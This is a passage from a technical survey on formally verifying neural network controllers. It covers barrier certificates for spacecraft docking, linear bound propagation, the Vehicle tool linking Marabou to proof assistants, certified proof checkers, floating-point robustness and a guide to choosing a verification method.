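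Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had scaled continuous-time verification of learned certificates beyond simple linear controllers. The thousand-neuron result contradicts a literal reading of this claim, but the claim seems to fit certificates that are neural networks. The rate of change of such a certificate is the gradient of the certificate network multiplied by a nonlinear expression containing the controller network.

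### Spacecraft docking with a network verifier

In discrete time, the query can be much simpler. If the plant is linear and both the controller and the certificate use ReLUs, B(F(x)) is piecewise linear, so a dedicated network verifier can replace the general SMT solver.

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used the verifier Marabou in this way on a spacecraft docking problem with four state variables. The spacecraft must reach a small region around its target and obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. They approximated the curved boundary of this limit conservatively with straight pieces.

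Their certificate V proves that the spacecraft obeys the limit and reaches the goal. V is at most β on the initial set and at least α on the unsafe set, where α is greater than β, and it is never below a constant γ. Outside the goal, wherever V is at most β, it must fall by at least ε in each step. V therefore can't climb to α. Since V starts at or below β and can't fall below γ, the spacecraft reaches the goal within about (β − γ)/ε steps.

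Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate together, added Marabou's counterexamples to the training data with extra weight, and repeated this until Marabou found no more. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) had already trained the two networks together, using an interval-based SMT solver as the checker, and suggested other verification methods as a way to improve scalability. Joint training has an advantage over checking a finished controller because either network can be changed in response to a counterexample.

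Mandal and colleagues also used k-induction to prove that the spacecraft doesn't drift away forever. The property was that after k steps either the distance or the speed has fallen. Marabou proved it in all 71 subregions of the state space, with k between 1 and 12. The median time was under 2 seconds, but the longest was 4,296 seconds, and the recorded times add up to about 3.8 hours. Proving that the spacecraft docks would also require a proof that it keeps getting closer once it has started to approach, which they left to future work.

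The successes depended on changing the controller. The original network had two layers of 256 neurons, and in many regions Marabou found counterexamples for every k Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft first moved steadily away from its target and turned round only after many steps. The researchers cut each layer to 20 neurons, replaced tanh with ReLU, reduced the starting distance in training from 150 metres to 5, and changed the reward to favour direct approaches.

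Three attempts at reachability analysis on the same problem, forward, backward and on a grid, all failed. The grid method kept producing paths through neighbouring cells that no real trajectory follows. This suggests that a certificate can succeed where enclosures become too loose, but it does not establish a general ranking of the methods. The certificate result does not settle the docking benchmark that remains open in the 2026 competition, because that benchmark has the larger, 256-neuron layers.

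### Linear bounds instead of dReal

Continuous-time conditions also need bounds on the gradient of B. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) obtains them by extending CROWN's linear bounds from the network's output to its gradient. Because the condition multiplies this gradient by the plant's dynamics, the paper also derives linear upper and lower bounds on each product.

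One approach divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and uses bounds to test the barrier condition on each piece. If the bounds neither prove the condition nor show a violation, the method splits the piece across its longest edge and tests both halves. The pieces are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once.

The table shows their results on six benchmarks. The networks are barrier functions with tanh activations, not controllers. For plants with a free control input, the check establishes only that a safe action exists in each state, and a separate controller or filter must choose that action.

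| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

When both methods finished, the one using linear bounds was more than 300 times faster on the same networks. Part of the speedup comes from the graphics card, although it was an old model with 6 GB of memory.

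Most of the remaining variation comes from the number of regions. The networks with two layers of 64 neurons took between 1.66 and 2,147 seconds, but always about 1 or 2 milliseconds per region. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per region. As with splitting in reachability analysis, the number of regions can grow steeply with the number of state variables. Faster bounds allow larger networks but do little to slow this growth. Most of the splitting occurs where B or its condition is close to zero, so a certificate with wider margins takes less time to check.

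### ReLU certificates and their kinks

If B is a ReLU network, it has no gradient at its kinks, and some earlier methods assigned one there without justification. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact condition instead. The method finds one linear region that the boundary B = 0 crosses, then follows the boundary from region to region. In each region B is linear, and the system's motion at the boundary must not increase B.

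The earlier exact condition also required checking combinations of regions that meet at a kink, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Ren and colleagues show that checking the individual regions is enough. For nonlinear plants, they run dReal on one region at a time, much as Mosaic passes small polynomial problems to an SMT solver. Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, a violation proves that the proposed set is not invariant. As with the car at 2.95, this refutes the certificate but leaves open whether the loop is safe.

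Another way to reduce the work is to verify the barrier conditions during training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) does this by propagating whole sets of states through the network instead of single samples, which removes the separate cycle of training and checking.

### Thousands of state variables

The largest certificates come from monotone plants, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. Traffic networks often behave like this, since more cars on one road don't lead to fewer cars on the next. Alavi and colleagues also require that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe. They prove that every safe loop of this kind has a monotone certificate.

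When the system and the barrier function B are both monotone, the next state and B are largest at the top corner of a box of states. If B is at most zero after a step from that corner, it is at most zero after a step from anywhere in the box, so one simulation replaces a dense sample. Under conditions on how the boxes are chosen, the number of simulations grows linearly with the number of state variables. Alavi and colleagues certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000.

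Most of the loops in the earlier sections lack this structure. Even the one-neuron car is not monotone, because above 1, starting farther from the obstacle makes the next position closer to it. A controller that corrects errors usually pushes harder the farther the state is from its target, which can break monotonicity. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. Such an embedding typically tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so it can bring back the looseness of interval arithmetic.

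## Proof assistants, finite precision and what must be trusted

Proofs with envelopes and barrier certificates both depend on a solver's result that some formula has no solution. A general-purpose proof assistant can use that result in a larger proof. In Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL or Lean, a person writes definitions and arguments in a formal language, and a program checks every step. Unlike KeYmaera X, these assistants are not limited to dynamical systems, so engineers can model the plant with any mathematics the libraries support.

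The neural network is the difficult part to verify in a proof assistant. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest network verified purely inside one at a few hundred neurons. Vehicle, a specification language and compiler, therefore leaves the network to a separate verifier, as VerSAILLE does. In VerSAILLE, a pen-and-paper theorem connects the proof about the plant to the verifier's result, and no program checks that both tools worked on the same property. With Vehicle, the user writes the property once, and the compiler turns it into a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for the proof assistant.

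### A car in a cross-wind

The main example is a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore posed in 1990, with a network in place of their controller. A car drives along a road that extends 3 units to each side of its centre line. The wind w changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor reading s is off by at most 0.25. The network N takes the new and old readings and changes the car's sideways velocity v. If y is the sideways position and a prime marks a new value, one step is

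w′ = w + shift, y′ = y + v + w′, s′ = y′ + error, v′ = v + N(s′, s).

The Agda proof needs one property of the network. Whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

|N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

Some algebra shows why this is enough. Write r for the expression between the bars, and e and e′ for the old and new sensor errors. Substituting the equations into one another gives

y′ + v′ + w′ = r − 2e′ + e.

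The left side is where the car will be one step later if the wind stays the same. The right side is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2 in magnitude. The wind can add at most 1, so the car stays less than 3 from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, and the same argument applies. Daggitt and colleagues prove this by induction over a list of wind shifts and sensor errors. The list can have any length, so the guarantee has no time limit.

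The network takes readings rescaled from [−4, 4] metres to [0, 1], so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled new and old readings, a violation on the upper side becomes N + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25. An engineer who did this conversion by hand could easily get a constant wrong and verify a different property from the one in the Agda proof. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of linking the original property to its rescaled form the embedding gap, and Vehicle does the conversion automatically.

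Marabou then looks for a violation on either side. If it finds none, Vehicle stores the result with a hash of the network file and exports the property to Agda. In Agda, the network is a postulate, with a name and a type but no definition, and the proof of its property calls Vehicle. Agda users recheck their files several times a minute, so Vehicle compares the hash instead of running Marabou again. If someone retrains the network, the hash changes and the Agda proof fails.

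### Which properties Vehicle can import

Marabou accepts only linear constraints, and it can't handle properties that alternate "for all" with "there exists". Vehicle rejects properties outside these limits with an explanation. The plant can still be nonlinear, because the proof assistant handles the reasoning about it, but the property required of the network must be linear in the network's inputs and outputs. This rules out the cruise-control envelope described earlier, which contains the square of the closing speed. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* leaves out the ARCH-COMP benchmarks for this reason. Vehicle's language can already express nonlinear properties, but the solvers that handle them, such as NCubeV, don't yet support the standard input format that Vehicle needs.

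Some nonlinear plants still lead to a linear property. The same 2026 work proves the safety of a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. After a dose D, the concentration in the blood follows

C(t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. This is nonlinear in time but linear in the dose, and the time of the peak doesn't depend on the dose. With the rates in the example, 3.5 and 4.5, the peak is about 0.323D/V.

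The proof assumes that doses are at least as far apart as the time to the peak. By the time of a new dose, the concentration from every earlier one is therefore falling. The total can never exceed the present concentration plus the new dose's peak, so it is enough for the network to satisfy

present concentration + 0.323D/V ≤ safe limit.

Marabou verified a version of this for a network with five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The Rocq proof, about 1,200 lines long, covers the calculus and the rounding of the exponentials to usable constants. It gives a guarantee for unlimited time on a continuous plant, apparently the first for a neural controller in a general-purpose proof assistant. The guarantee is weak evidence of good dosing, because a network that never gave any drug would also pass. The researchers built this network to show that the property can be met, and they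 used a simple model of the body with a single compartment.

### The same proof in four assistants

The cross-wind proof now exists in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, an industrial prover. Connecting Vehicle to each of them took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle's compiler, plus a supporting library in the prover.

| Assistant | How the network appears | Notices a changed network file | Numbers available |
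|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | postulate | yes | fractions only |
| Rocq | hidden function with an axiom | yes | real numbers and calculus |
| Isabelle/HOL | assumption attached to the theorems | no | real numbers |
| Imandra | hidden function with an axiom | no | real numbers, but no exponentials or derivatives in the standard library |

Agda's fractions are adequate for proofs about ReLU networks but not tanh networks. The drug proof would require extending the Agda and Imandra libraries, while Isabelle/HOL already has most of the mathematics. Isabelle/HOL also makes the dependence on the verifier most explicit, because the network's property appears as an assumption of the safety theorem instead of a global axiom.

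### Putting the network itself into the assistant

Other researchers define the network inside the assistant, so that the proof can refer to its actual weights. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a library for doing this in Imandra. Similar attempts exist in Rocq and Isabelle/HOL, but they have all had trouble scaling and support only 3 kinds of network operation, whereas PyTorch has about 3,500.

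*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) supports far more operations in Lean 4. Users can define, train and run a network in Lean, and Lean can compute bounds on the same definition. In one test, Lean certified that a digit classifier with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layer was robust to small changes on 318 of 360 test images. Checking each image took 0.032 milliseconds on average.

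Larger networks are harder to verify. On 30 problems from a standard set of digit-recognition networks, bounds computed in Lean showed 6 to be safe, while an external program reported 13 as safe. Even those 6 results are not proofs in the strictest sense, because Lean computed the bounds with fast floating-point arithmetic, which its logical core cannot check.

George and colleagues also provide an exact model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic inside Lean, but it is very slow. They tested it on one stage of a method that trains a controller together with a stability certificate, using a network 100 neurons wide. The stage took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean, roughly 80,000 times as long. This makes Lean reasonable for checking a finished result but too slow to search for one.

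### The kernel and the verifier

The trusted base of a proof is all the code and assumptions that must be correct for the proof to establish its claim. Many proof assistants keep the trusted code small by checking every inference with a short program called the kernel. Bugs in the proof-search tools can't make the assistant accept a wrong proof, because the kernel will reject any wrong step.

This protection doesn't cover facts that come from outside the proof assistant. When Vehicle exports the network's property, the assistant accepts it without evidence. If Marabou made a mistake, the resulting proof would be valid but rest on a false claim. Users must also trust Vehicle's compiler. Daggitt and colleagues have formally proved that their translation into training losses and verifier queries is correct, but they haven't done so for the export to proof assistants. The 2026 work adds a written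 proof for part of the export, but this proof assumes that components such as the type checker are correct.

Marabou is the larger worry. According to Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, every network verifier is prone to bugs and numerical errors, and other researchers have exploited such errors to produce wrong results. Proving all of Marabou correct would be nearly infeasible, but it can produce a certificate for each answer that a much smaller program can check.

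### What a certificate contains

If Marabou claims that a violation exists, it supplies an input, and anyone can run the network on it. A claim that none exists needs more evidence. Take the half-second version of the one-neuron car, and suppose the query asks whether a start p between 0.1 and 3 can lead to a next position q ≤ 0. If f is the output of the neuron, then

q − p + 0.75f = 0.

The verifier considers both states of the neuron:

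- **Off:** f is 0. With q ≤ 0 and p ≥ 0.1, the left side is at most −0.1, so it cannot be zero.
- **On:** f = p − 1, or f − p + 1 = 0. Subtracting 0.75 times this from the equation above gives q − 0.25p − 0.75 = 0, but the left side is at most −0.775.

The certificate records the split and the multipliers, which are 1 for the "off" case and 1 and −0.75 for the "on" case. Finding suitable multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and comparison. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

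For a larger network, the certificate is a tree of such splits with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The certificate also includes separately justified steps that tighten the bounds on individual neurons (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). The number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

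### Proving the checker

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker, written in C++, uses floating-point arithmetic and so can make its own rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker, Imarabou, in Imandra. Imarabou computes with exact numbers, and because Imandra is both a programming language and a prover, they can reason about the same program that they run.

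They proved that if the multipliers pass the check, the linear constraints have no solution. They also proved some facts about how the checker handles splits and bound tightening. They left a proof of the entire checker to later work, so "certified" applies to its mathematical core.

In Desmartin and colleagues' comparison, exact arithmetic made their checker more reliable but less scalable than the C++ checker. They hope to improve scalability with better data structures. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), offered several checking modes so that users could choose their own balance between reliability and scalability.

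Vehicle does not yet use these certificates. If it did, Isabelle/HOL could replace the assumption about the network with a checked proof, and users would no longer need to trust Marabou. Many other verifiers would need certificates of their own. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that newer tools with probabilistic guarantees have none, and that checking their results would require formal libraries for probability theory or differential equations.

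### When real-number proofs fail on real hardware

A perfectly checked proof may still not apply to the deployed controller. The proofs about the one-neuron car assume that the network computes with real numbers, the sensor is exact and the motor delivers exactly the commanded velocity. Under these assumptions, with one-second steps, the car is safe from every start between 0 and 3. A car that starts at 2.9999 moves to 0.00005, but it crashes if rounding makes its velocity too negative by 0.0001.

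Starting farther from the edge doesn't keep the car safe indefinitely, because the network never moves the car away from the obstacle below 1. If the motor lets the car creep forward at 0.001 units per second, a car that stopped at 0.05 hits the obstacle after 50 seconds.

Sometimes adding a margin to the network's property is enough to account for rounding. In the cross-wind example, if rounding changes the network's output by at most 0.05, the engineer can require the real-number network to stay within 1.20 instead of 1.25. The rounded network then stays within 1.25, so the rest of the proof still holds. This does not work for envelopes that leave no room for a margin.

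### A game between the controller and the errors

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE to controllers with bounded errors. It treats safety as a game between two players, Demon and Angel, whose names come from game logic. Demon chooses the control actions and tries to keep the system safe, while Angel chooses the errors and whatever the plant model leaves open, and tries to cause a violation. An envelope is robust if Demon can always win using only actions the envelope permits.

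An ordinary safety proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that every permitted action is safe when carried out exactly, and Angel can turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. The researchers give a sufficient condition for robustness. For every state in the invariant and every sensor reading that the errors allow, the envelope must permit some action that stays acceptable in the true state after any allowed change to the action.

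Suppose the envelope allows the car only to stand still or move towards the obstacle. Close to the obstacle, even standing still is unsafe if the velocity can be slightly wrong. Braking earlier doesn't help, because repeated errors can still push the car forward. If the envelope also allows reversing, Demon can always move away, so the envelope is robust to small errors.

A robust envelope only shows that a good action exists. The network must actually choose one. For a velocity error ε of at most δ, the network verifier therefore has to show that

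p > 0 ∧ |ε| ≤ δ ∧ p + T(N(p) + ε) ≤ 0

has no solution. The one-neuron car fails this check for any δ above zero, because it never reverses. Now remove the ReLU from its controller, so that N(p) = −1.5(p − 1) and the car backs away from any position below 1. With half-second steps, its next position is 0.25p + 0.75 + 0.5ε. This is positive for every p > 0 even with velocity errors of 1.5.

The game also makes failures easier to interpret. If the envelope isn't robust, retraining the network won't help until someone changes the envelope. If the envelope is robust but the network fails, the problem may be in the network. A failed robustness check doesn't always mean that the envelope is fragile, because the invariant may be too large, as in the original check.

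### From a proved error limit to hardware

Once the network passes the check with errors of up to δ, the program Daisy generates fixed-point code whose worst-case rounding error is below δ. Fixed-point numbers have a set number of binary digits after the point and suit small, fast hardware. Daisy can give different variables different numbers of bits.

Teuber and colleagues first tried this on a robot that approaches a wall with a velocity of M − 100/(p + 10), where p is its distance from the wall. With M = 10 the robot would stand still at the wall, which leaves no margin for error. Lowering M to 9.5 makes it back away at 0.5, which was enough for a proof that tolerates errors of 0.25 in both the sensor and the velocity. Ordinary 32-bit code has a rounding error of about 0.000005, far less than the proof allows. Daisy needed at most 17 bits, and its code took 30 machine cycles instead of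 68.

They next found that the cruise-control envelope from the original VerSAILLE study was not robust. At the edge of its invariant, only full braking keeps the car safe, and the proof assumes the brakes deliver exactly that force. They revised the envelope, proved the new version safe, and verified the network with acceleration errors of up to 1.

They also trained a cruise controller that chooses among three accelerations, and returned to the two aircraft networks that VerSAILLE had proved safe. Any error, however small, can change what these networks choose for some inputs. The check tests whether these changes occur only where the new choice is also safe.

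| Network | Check without errors | Check with errors | Time to generate code | Bits needed with one width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 32 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 42 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 42 |

All four networks passed. Allowing for errors made the check take between 1 and 4.6 times as long, which is acceptable because engineers run it only once per network. Mixing bit widths helped much less than it had for the robot, saving only 2% to 6% of the bits and hardly changing the running time. The continuous cruise controller needed about 32 bits even though it could tolerate an error of 1, probably because Daisy adds up worst-case errors across more than 12,000 weights and biases.

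The aircraft results keep the restrictions of the original proofs, such as the assumption that intruders fly level. The guarantee also depends on the error bounds being right for the actual sensors and actuators. Daisy can bound the rounding error, but someone has to measure or justify the rest.

### What each method asks its user to trust

The table compares the code that each kind of result relies on. Every result also relies on the plant model and the requirement, and no certificate can show that these are correct.

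| Result | Code that must be right |
|---|---|
| Replayed counterexample | the simulator and the program that evaluates the requirement |
| "Verified" by a reachability tool | the whole tool, including its network import, set calculations and rounding |
| VerSAILLE | KeYmaera X's core, Mathematica for its arithmetic, and NCubeV with the three solvers it uses |
| VerSAILLE with fixed-point code | all of the above, plus Daisy and the hardware compiler |
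| Vehicle | the assistant's kernel, Vehicle's compiler and Marabou |
| Vehicle with checked certificates (not yet available) | the assistant's kernel, the certificate checker and the remaining translation code |

A counterexample needs the least trust because the replay doesn't depend on how the search found it.

Reachability tools have no small kernel that checks their results. Running two independently written tools gives some protection because they are unlikely to share a bug, but both can still be given the same mistaken benchmark description. Most reachability tools also assume that the network computes with real numbers. Teuber and colleagues cite one reachability method that accounts for fixed-point errors, but only over a bounded horizon.

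A false proof is also more dangerous than a false counterexample, because it may go unnoticed until there is an accident. A false counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but the replay will usually expose it. It therefore makes sense to check proofs more thoroughly than counterexamples, and to run a falsification tool even on a loop that has passed verification.

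## Choosing a method and the order of work

An engineer with a trained controller and limited time must decide which of these four methods to try first. The table compares them. Its last column gives the largest cases described so far, which are not hard limits.

| Method | Answer | Horizon | Required knowledge | Human labour | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | a counterexample or nothing | bounded | a simulator and the permitted disturbances | writing the requirement, choosing what to vary | any network that runs; harder with more search variables |
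| Reachability analysis | safe, unsafe or unknown | bounded, unless the enclosure stops growing | plant equations and network weights | tuning step sizes, splits and tolerances | 12 state variables, or 500 neurons on a smaller plant |
| Envelope proof | safe, or the regions where the network breaks the rule | unlimited | plant equations, an envelope, an invariant and network weights | high for each plant, low for each new network | 270 ReLUs and a few inputs |
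| Solver-checked certificate | safe, or no certificate found | unlimited | plant equations, network weights and a suitable form for B | choosing the form of B, often simplifying the controller | 2 to 4 state variables with a neural controller; thousands for monotone plants |

### Five questions about the system

1. **Is there an equation for the plant, or only a simulator?** *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) calls reachability analysis "white-box" because it needs the plant's dynamics, and falsification "black-box" because it needs only inputs and outputs. With only a simulator, an engineer can search for counterexamples and use random samples to bound the failure probability. A proof would require equations, and if the engineer learns these from data, it covers the real plant only as far as they are right.
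2. **Does the safety claim have a time limit?** A docking manoeuvre ends, but a cruise controller may run for hours. If there is a limit, dividing it by the control period gives the number of passes through the network. The cruise-control and unicycle benchmarks need 50 passes each, and reachability tools verify both. The cart-pole needs 500 and is still open.
3. **Does anyone know a safe envelope?** If the claim has no time limit, this question matters most. For braking cars and aircraft avoidance, published envelopes exist, and the remaining work is mostly computation. Without one, the choice is between deriving an envelope by hand and letting a program look for a barrier certificate.
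4. **How large are the plant and the network?** Extra network inputs hurt an envelope check most, while a long horizon or a wide initial set hurts reachability analysis. If the network is too large for any verifier, the engineer can train a smaller one or put a shield around it. The shield checks only the chosen action, so the network's size doesn't matter.
5. **Who must accept the result?** A colleague who has to fix the controller needs a counterexample that replays. An outside assessor may ask how much code the proof relies on. Mitsch objects to reachability tools partly because users must trust so much of it.

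The answers can conflict. None of the proof methods works well for a plant with 12 state variables, no known envelope and an unlimited horizon. The engineer might prove a bounded claim and state its limit, or simplify the controller until a certificate is feasible.

### Five verifiers on the same cruise controller

Few studies run several of these methods on the same loop. The appendix to the VerSAILLE paper does, using the cruise controller with 256 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues ran four reachability tools from the 2022 ARCH-COMP competition on a tiny part of the state space that NCubeV had covered.

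| Tool | Settings tried | Share of states | Time | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 0.009% | 711 s | safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 0.009% | not given | unknown |
| CORA | 10 | 0.009% | not given | unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | 0.009% | not given | unknown |
| NCubeV | 1 | 100% | 124 s | safe for unlimited time |

The controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so NNV's proof covers a single control period. At NNV's rate, covering all the states for that period would take about 91 days, although many computers could share the work.

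The researchers who produced these figures were testing their own method, and they also chose the settings for its competitors. The tools also performed different tasks, as Teuber and colleagues stress. NCubeV was given an envelope and an invariant that people had already worked out and proved, and its 124 seconds exclude that work. The reachability tools had to analyse the car's motion and the network together.

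The rows may also be for networks with different weights. According to the text, the reachability tools ran on the original network, whereas NCubeV took 124 seconds on the retrained one, which is safe only outside the excluded region of very short gaps.

The poor reachability results also don't carry over to cruise control in general. In the 2026 competition, tools verified a different cruise control system, with six state variables and 100 neurons, for 5 seconds. One possible reason for the difference is that the car in the VerSAILLE study has an extreme range of accelerations, from −100 to 100. If a tool's bounds on the acceleration are too wide by a tenth of that range, its bounds on the speed are too wide by 2 after one control period. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency of reachability tools depends greatly on the plant and the chosen input region.

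NNV could still have given an unlimited guarantee by showing that no trajectory leaves the invariant within one control period. As described earlier, when Teuber and colleagues tried this, NNV also passed a network that can crash, because they left out all states whose closing speed was within 5 of the invariant's boundary. For gaps between 2 and 3, the boundary lies at closing speeds of about 20 to 24, so they discarded a large share of the dangerous states.

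The comparison with general-purpose solvers is fairer, because they were tested on the same question and the same two networks as NCubeV. All six failed. Z3 and its variant Z3++ stopped without an answer after 8 to 43 minutes, and Mathematica, dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT ran out of memory or time. Teuber and colleagues also reconstructed an earlier method that replaces curved constraints with boxes before calling Z3. It was still running on the original network after 50 hours. These results are good evidence that a network check needs a specialised verifier, but they don't show whether an envelope proof is better than reachability analysis.

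### A theorem prover in a reachability competition

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for nonlinear plants without neural networks, in which KeYmaera X competes alongside reachability tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2025) reports seven benchmarks but does not rank the tools.

| Benchmark | Reachability tools that reported a result | KeYmaera X |
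|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction, three settings | 4 tools, 69 to 6,287 s per setting | 0.5 s for all three |
| Predator and prey | 4 tools, 1.2 to 96 s | 5.8 s, for part of the problem |
| Car following a planned path | 3 tools, 150 to 357 s | 27 s, for the limits on steering and acceleration only |
| Coupled oscillators, 7 s | 3 tools, 1.5 to 990 s | 35 s, for a simplified model over 0.1 s |
| Enzyme model, widest initial set, 20 time units | 4 tools, 5.1 to 1,942 s | 0.1 time units only |
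| Spacecraft rendezvous | 3 tools, 35 to 147 s | no proof |
| Power grid | 1 tool, 311 s | no proof |

The chemical reaction shows theorem proving at its best. Three concentrations x, y and z change according to

x′ = −αx + βyz, y′ = αx − βyz − γy², z′ = γy².

The task is to enclose the sum of the three concentrations after 40 seconds to within 0.00001. The equations mix very fast and very slow changes, so the reachability tools needed between 5,895 and 147,066 integration steps. But the right-hand sides of the three equations add up to zero, so the sum never changes. KeYmaera X proved this in 326 proof steps, for unlimited time and any values of α, β and γ. The proof doesn't bound the individual concentrations, which the reachability tools also enclosed.

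The predator and prey populations have a conserved quantity too, and KeYmaera X used it to prove that they always stay on the same closed orbit. The benchmark also requires finding how often the orbit enters and leaves a certain circle. KeYmaera X could express a condition for the crossings, but its arithmetic solvers couldn't decide whether it held.

For the oscillators, the KeYmaera X team used no such shortcut. They approximated the motion by a polynomial with an error bound, much as a reachability tool would, and had KeYmaera X prove the bound from its axioms. This took 54 million proof steps for 0.1 seconds of motion. If the number of steps grew in proportion to time, the full 7 seconds would take nearly 4 billion. JuliaReach took 1.5 seconds to run the full problem. The competition results support using a theorem prover when somebody can find an invariant, and a reachability tool when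 the only option is to follow the motion numerically.

A theorem prover can sometimes find a proof without a handwritten script. For the chemical reaction, Geretti and colleagues supply both a short script and a one-line command that runs KeYmaera X's automatic proof search. The theorem-proving category described in EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) tests provers in three modes: fully automatic, with hints, and with a complete script. An engineer who compares proof times should check which mode produced them.

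### When to search first

A search is usually cheap, needs no equations, and produces a result that others can check. Its value as a first step depends on how much later work a counterexample would save. Suppose a search takes s hours and finds a counterexample with probability q, and a proof attempt takes c hours. Searching first takes s + (1 − q)c hours on average, and going straight to the proof takes c. Searching first therefore saves time if

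q > s/c.

A one-hour search before 80 hours of proof work is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.25% chance of finding a counterexample. CORA also searches for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

However, c should include only work that a counterexample would waste. An envelope proof remains useful even if the network turns out to be unsafe, and the network check took only hours of computing for the aircraft networks. If an envelope already exists, it is reasonable to run the network check straight away.

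A short search is still useful before anyone writes an envelope, because it can expose a bad requirement or a faulty simulator. For example, the magnet's reference signal moved too fast to follow, and the highway car's "brake" action made it accelerate. If a mistake like these went unnoticed, the work of proving an envelope would be wasted on the wrong system.

The engineer should decide in advance how long to search for failures before attempting a proof. The airship controller flew 30,000 steps without a crash, yet the proof attempt revealed unsafe actions in many states. A longer search of the same kind might only have delayed that attempt.

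### Designing the network to fit the envelope

Mitsch proposes starting from the envelope and training the network to satisfy it. His framework begins with an incomplete specification, a list of rules of the form "in situation P, choose an action that satisfies Q", where some rules lack the situation and others lack the action. For a car, an engineer may know that full braking is available but not when coasting is safe.

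The work then proceeds as follows:

1. Fill the gaps. The tool CESAR can derive some of the missing conditions from the plant model. Another tool, Fanoos, summarises what an existing network does in a given situation, or in which situations it takes a given action.
2. Prove the completed envelope safe in KeYmaera X.
3. Derive a monitor from it and turn the monitor into a number that says by how much an action passes or fails.
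4. Add this number to the reward during training.
5. Check the trained network against the monitor with a network verifier.
6. If the check fails, retrain the network, certify the regions where it is safe, or let a fallback controller take over in the unsafe ones.

Step 4 lets the network learn from a mistake before a crash occurs. In the earlier cruise-control example, coasting from a gap of 10 at a closing speed of 40 leaves a gap of 6, so a reward based on the current gap would not penalize the decision to coast. But full braking needs a distance of 8, so the safety margin is 6 − 8 = −2, and the car crashes 0.2 seconds later even if it brakes fully. The margin identifies the decision that caused the crash, whereas a penalty at impact arrives after two more decisions that could not have prevented it.

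A larger margin doesn't guarantee a safe network, because training may give up some of it for speed or comfort. Mitsch notes that how an engineer scales the margin can strongly influence learning. The network check in step 5 is therefore still necessary. The reward also has to favour progress, since a car that always stops may have an excellent safety margin. Mitsch suggests taking the progress part of the reward from a proof that the system can reach its goal, because such a proof often contains a measure of progress.

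The framework could also help find errors in training. Some learning methods use a second network, the critic, to predict how well an action will turn out. Comparing these predictions with the envelope may reveal states where they are too high. But a disagreement may instead mean that the envelope is too restrictive, and Mitsch lists how to tell these two cases apart as an open problem.

Mitsch's paper is a sketch and contains no experiments. The studies by Teuber, Prebet and their colleagues test parts of it. Retraining made the cruise controller safe almost everywhere, but the second highway network still failed its check. Starting with an envelope gives the engineer a precise target and, where the proof includes one, a fallback, but it doesn't ensure that training will reach the target.

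### The case for less manual proof

One argument for reachability analysis is that most projects have no envelope and nobody who can prove one. Sasaki and colleagues describe CORA's process as fully automatic for most of the neural benchmarks. CORA verified the power grid, which has 15 differential and 27 algebraic equations, in 311 seconds, while the KeYmaera X team expected to need manual arithmetic proofs for it.

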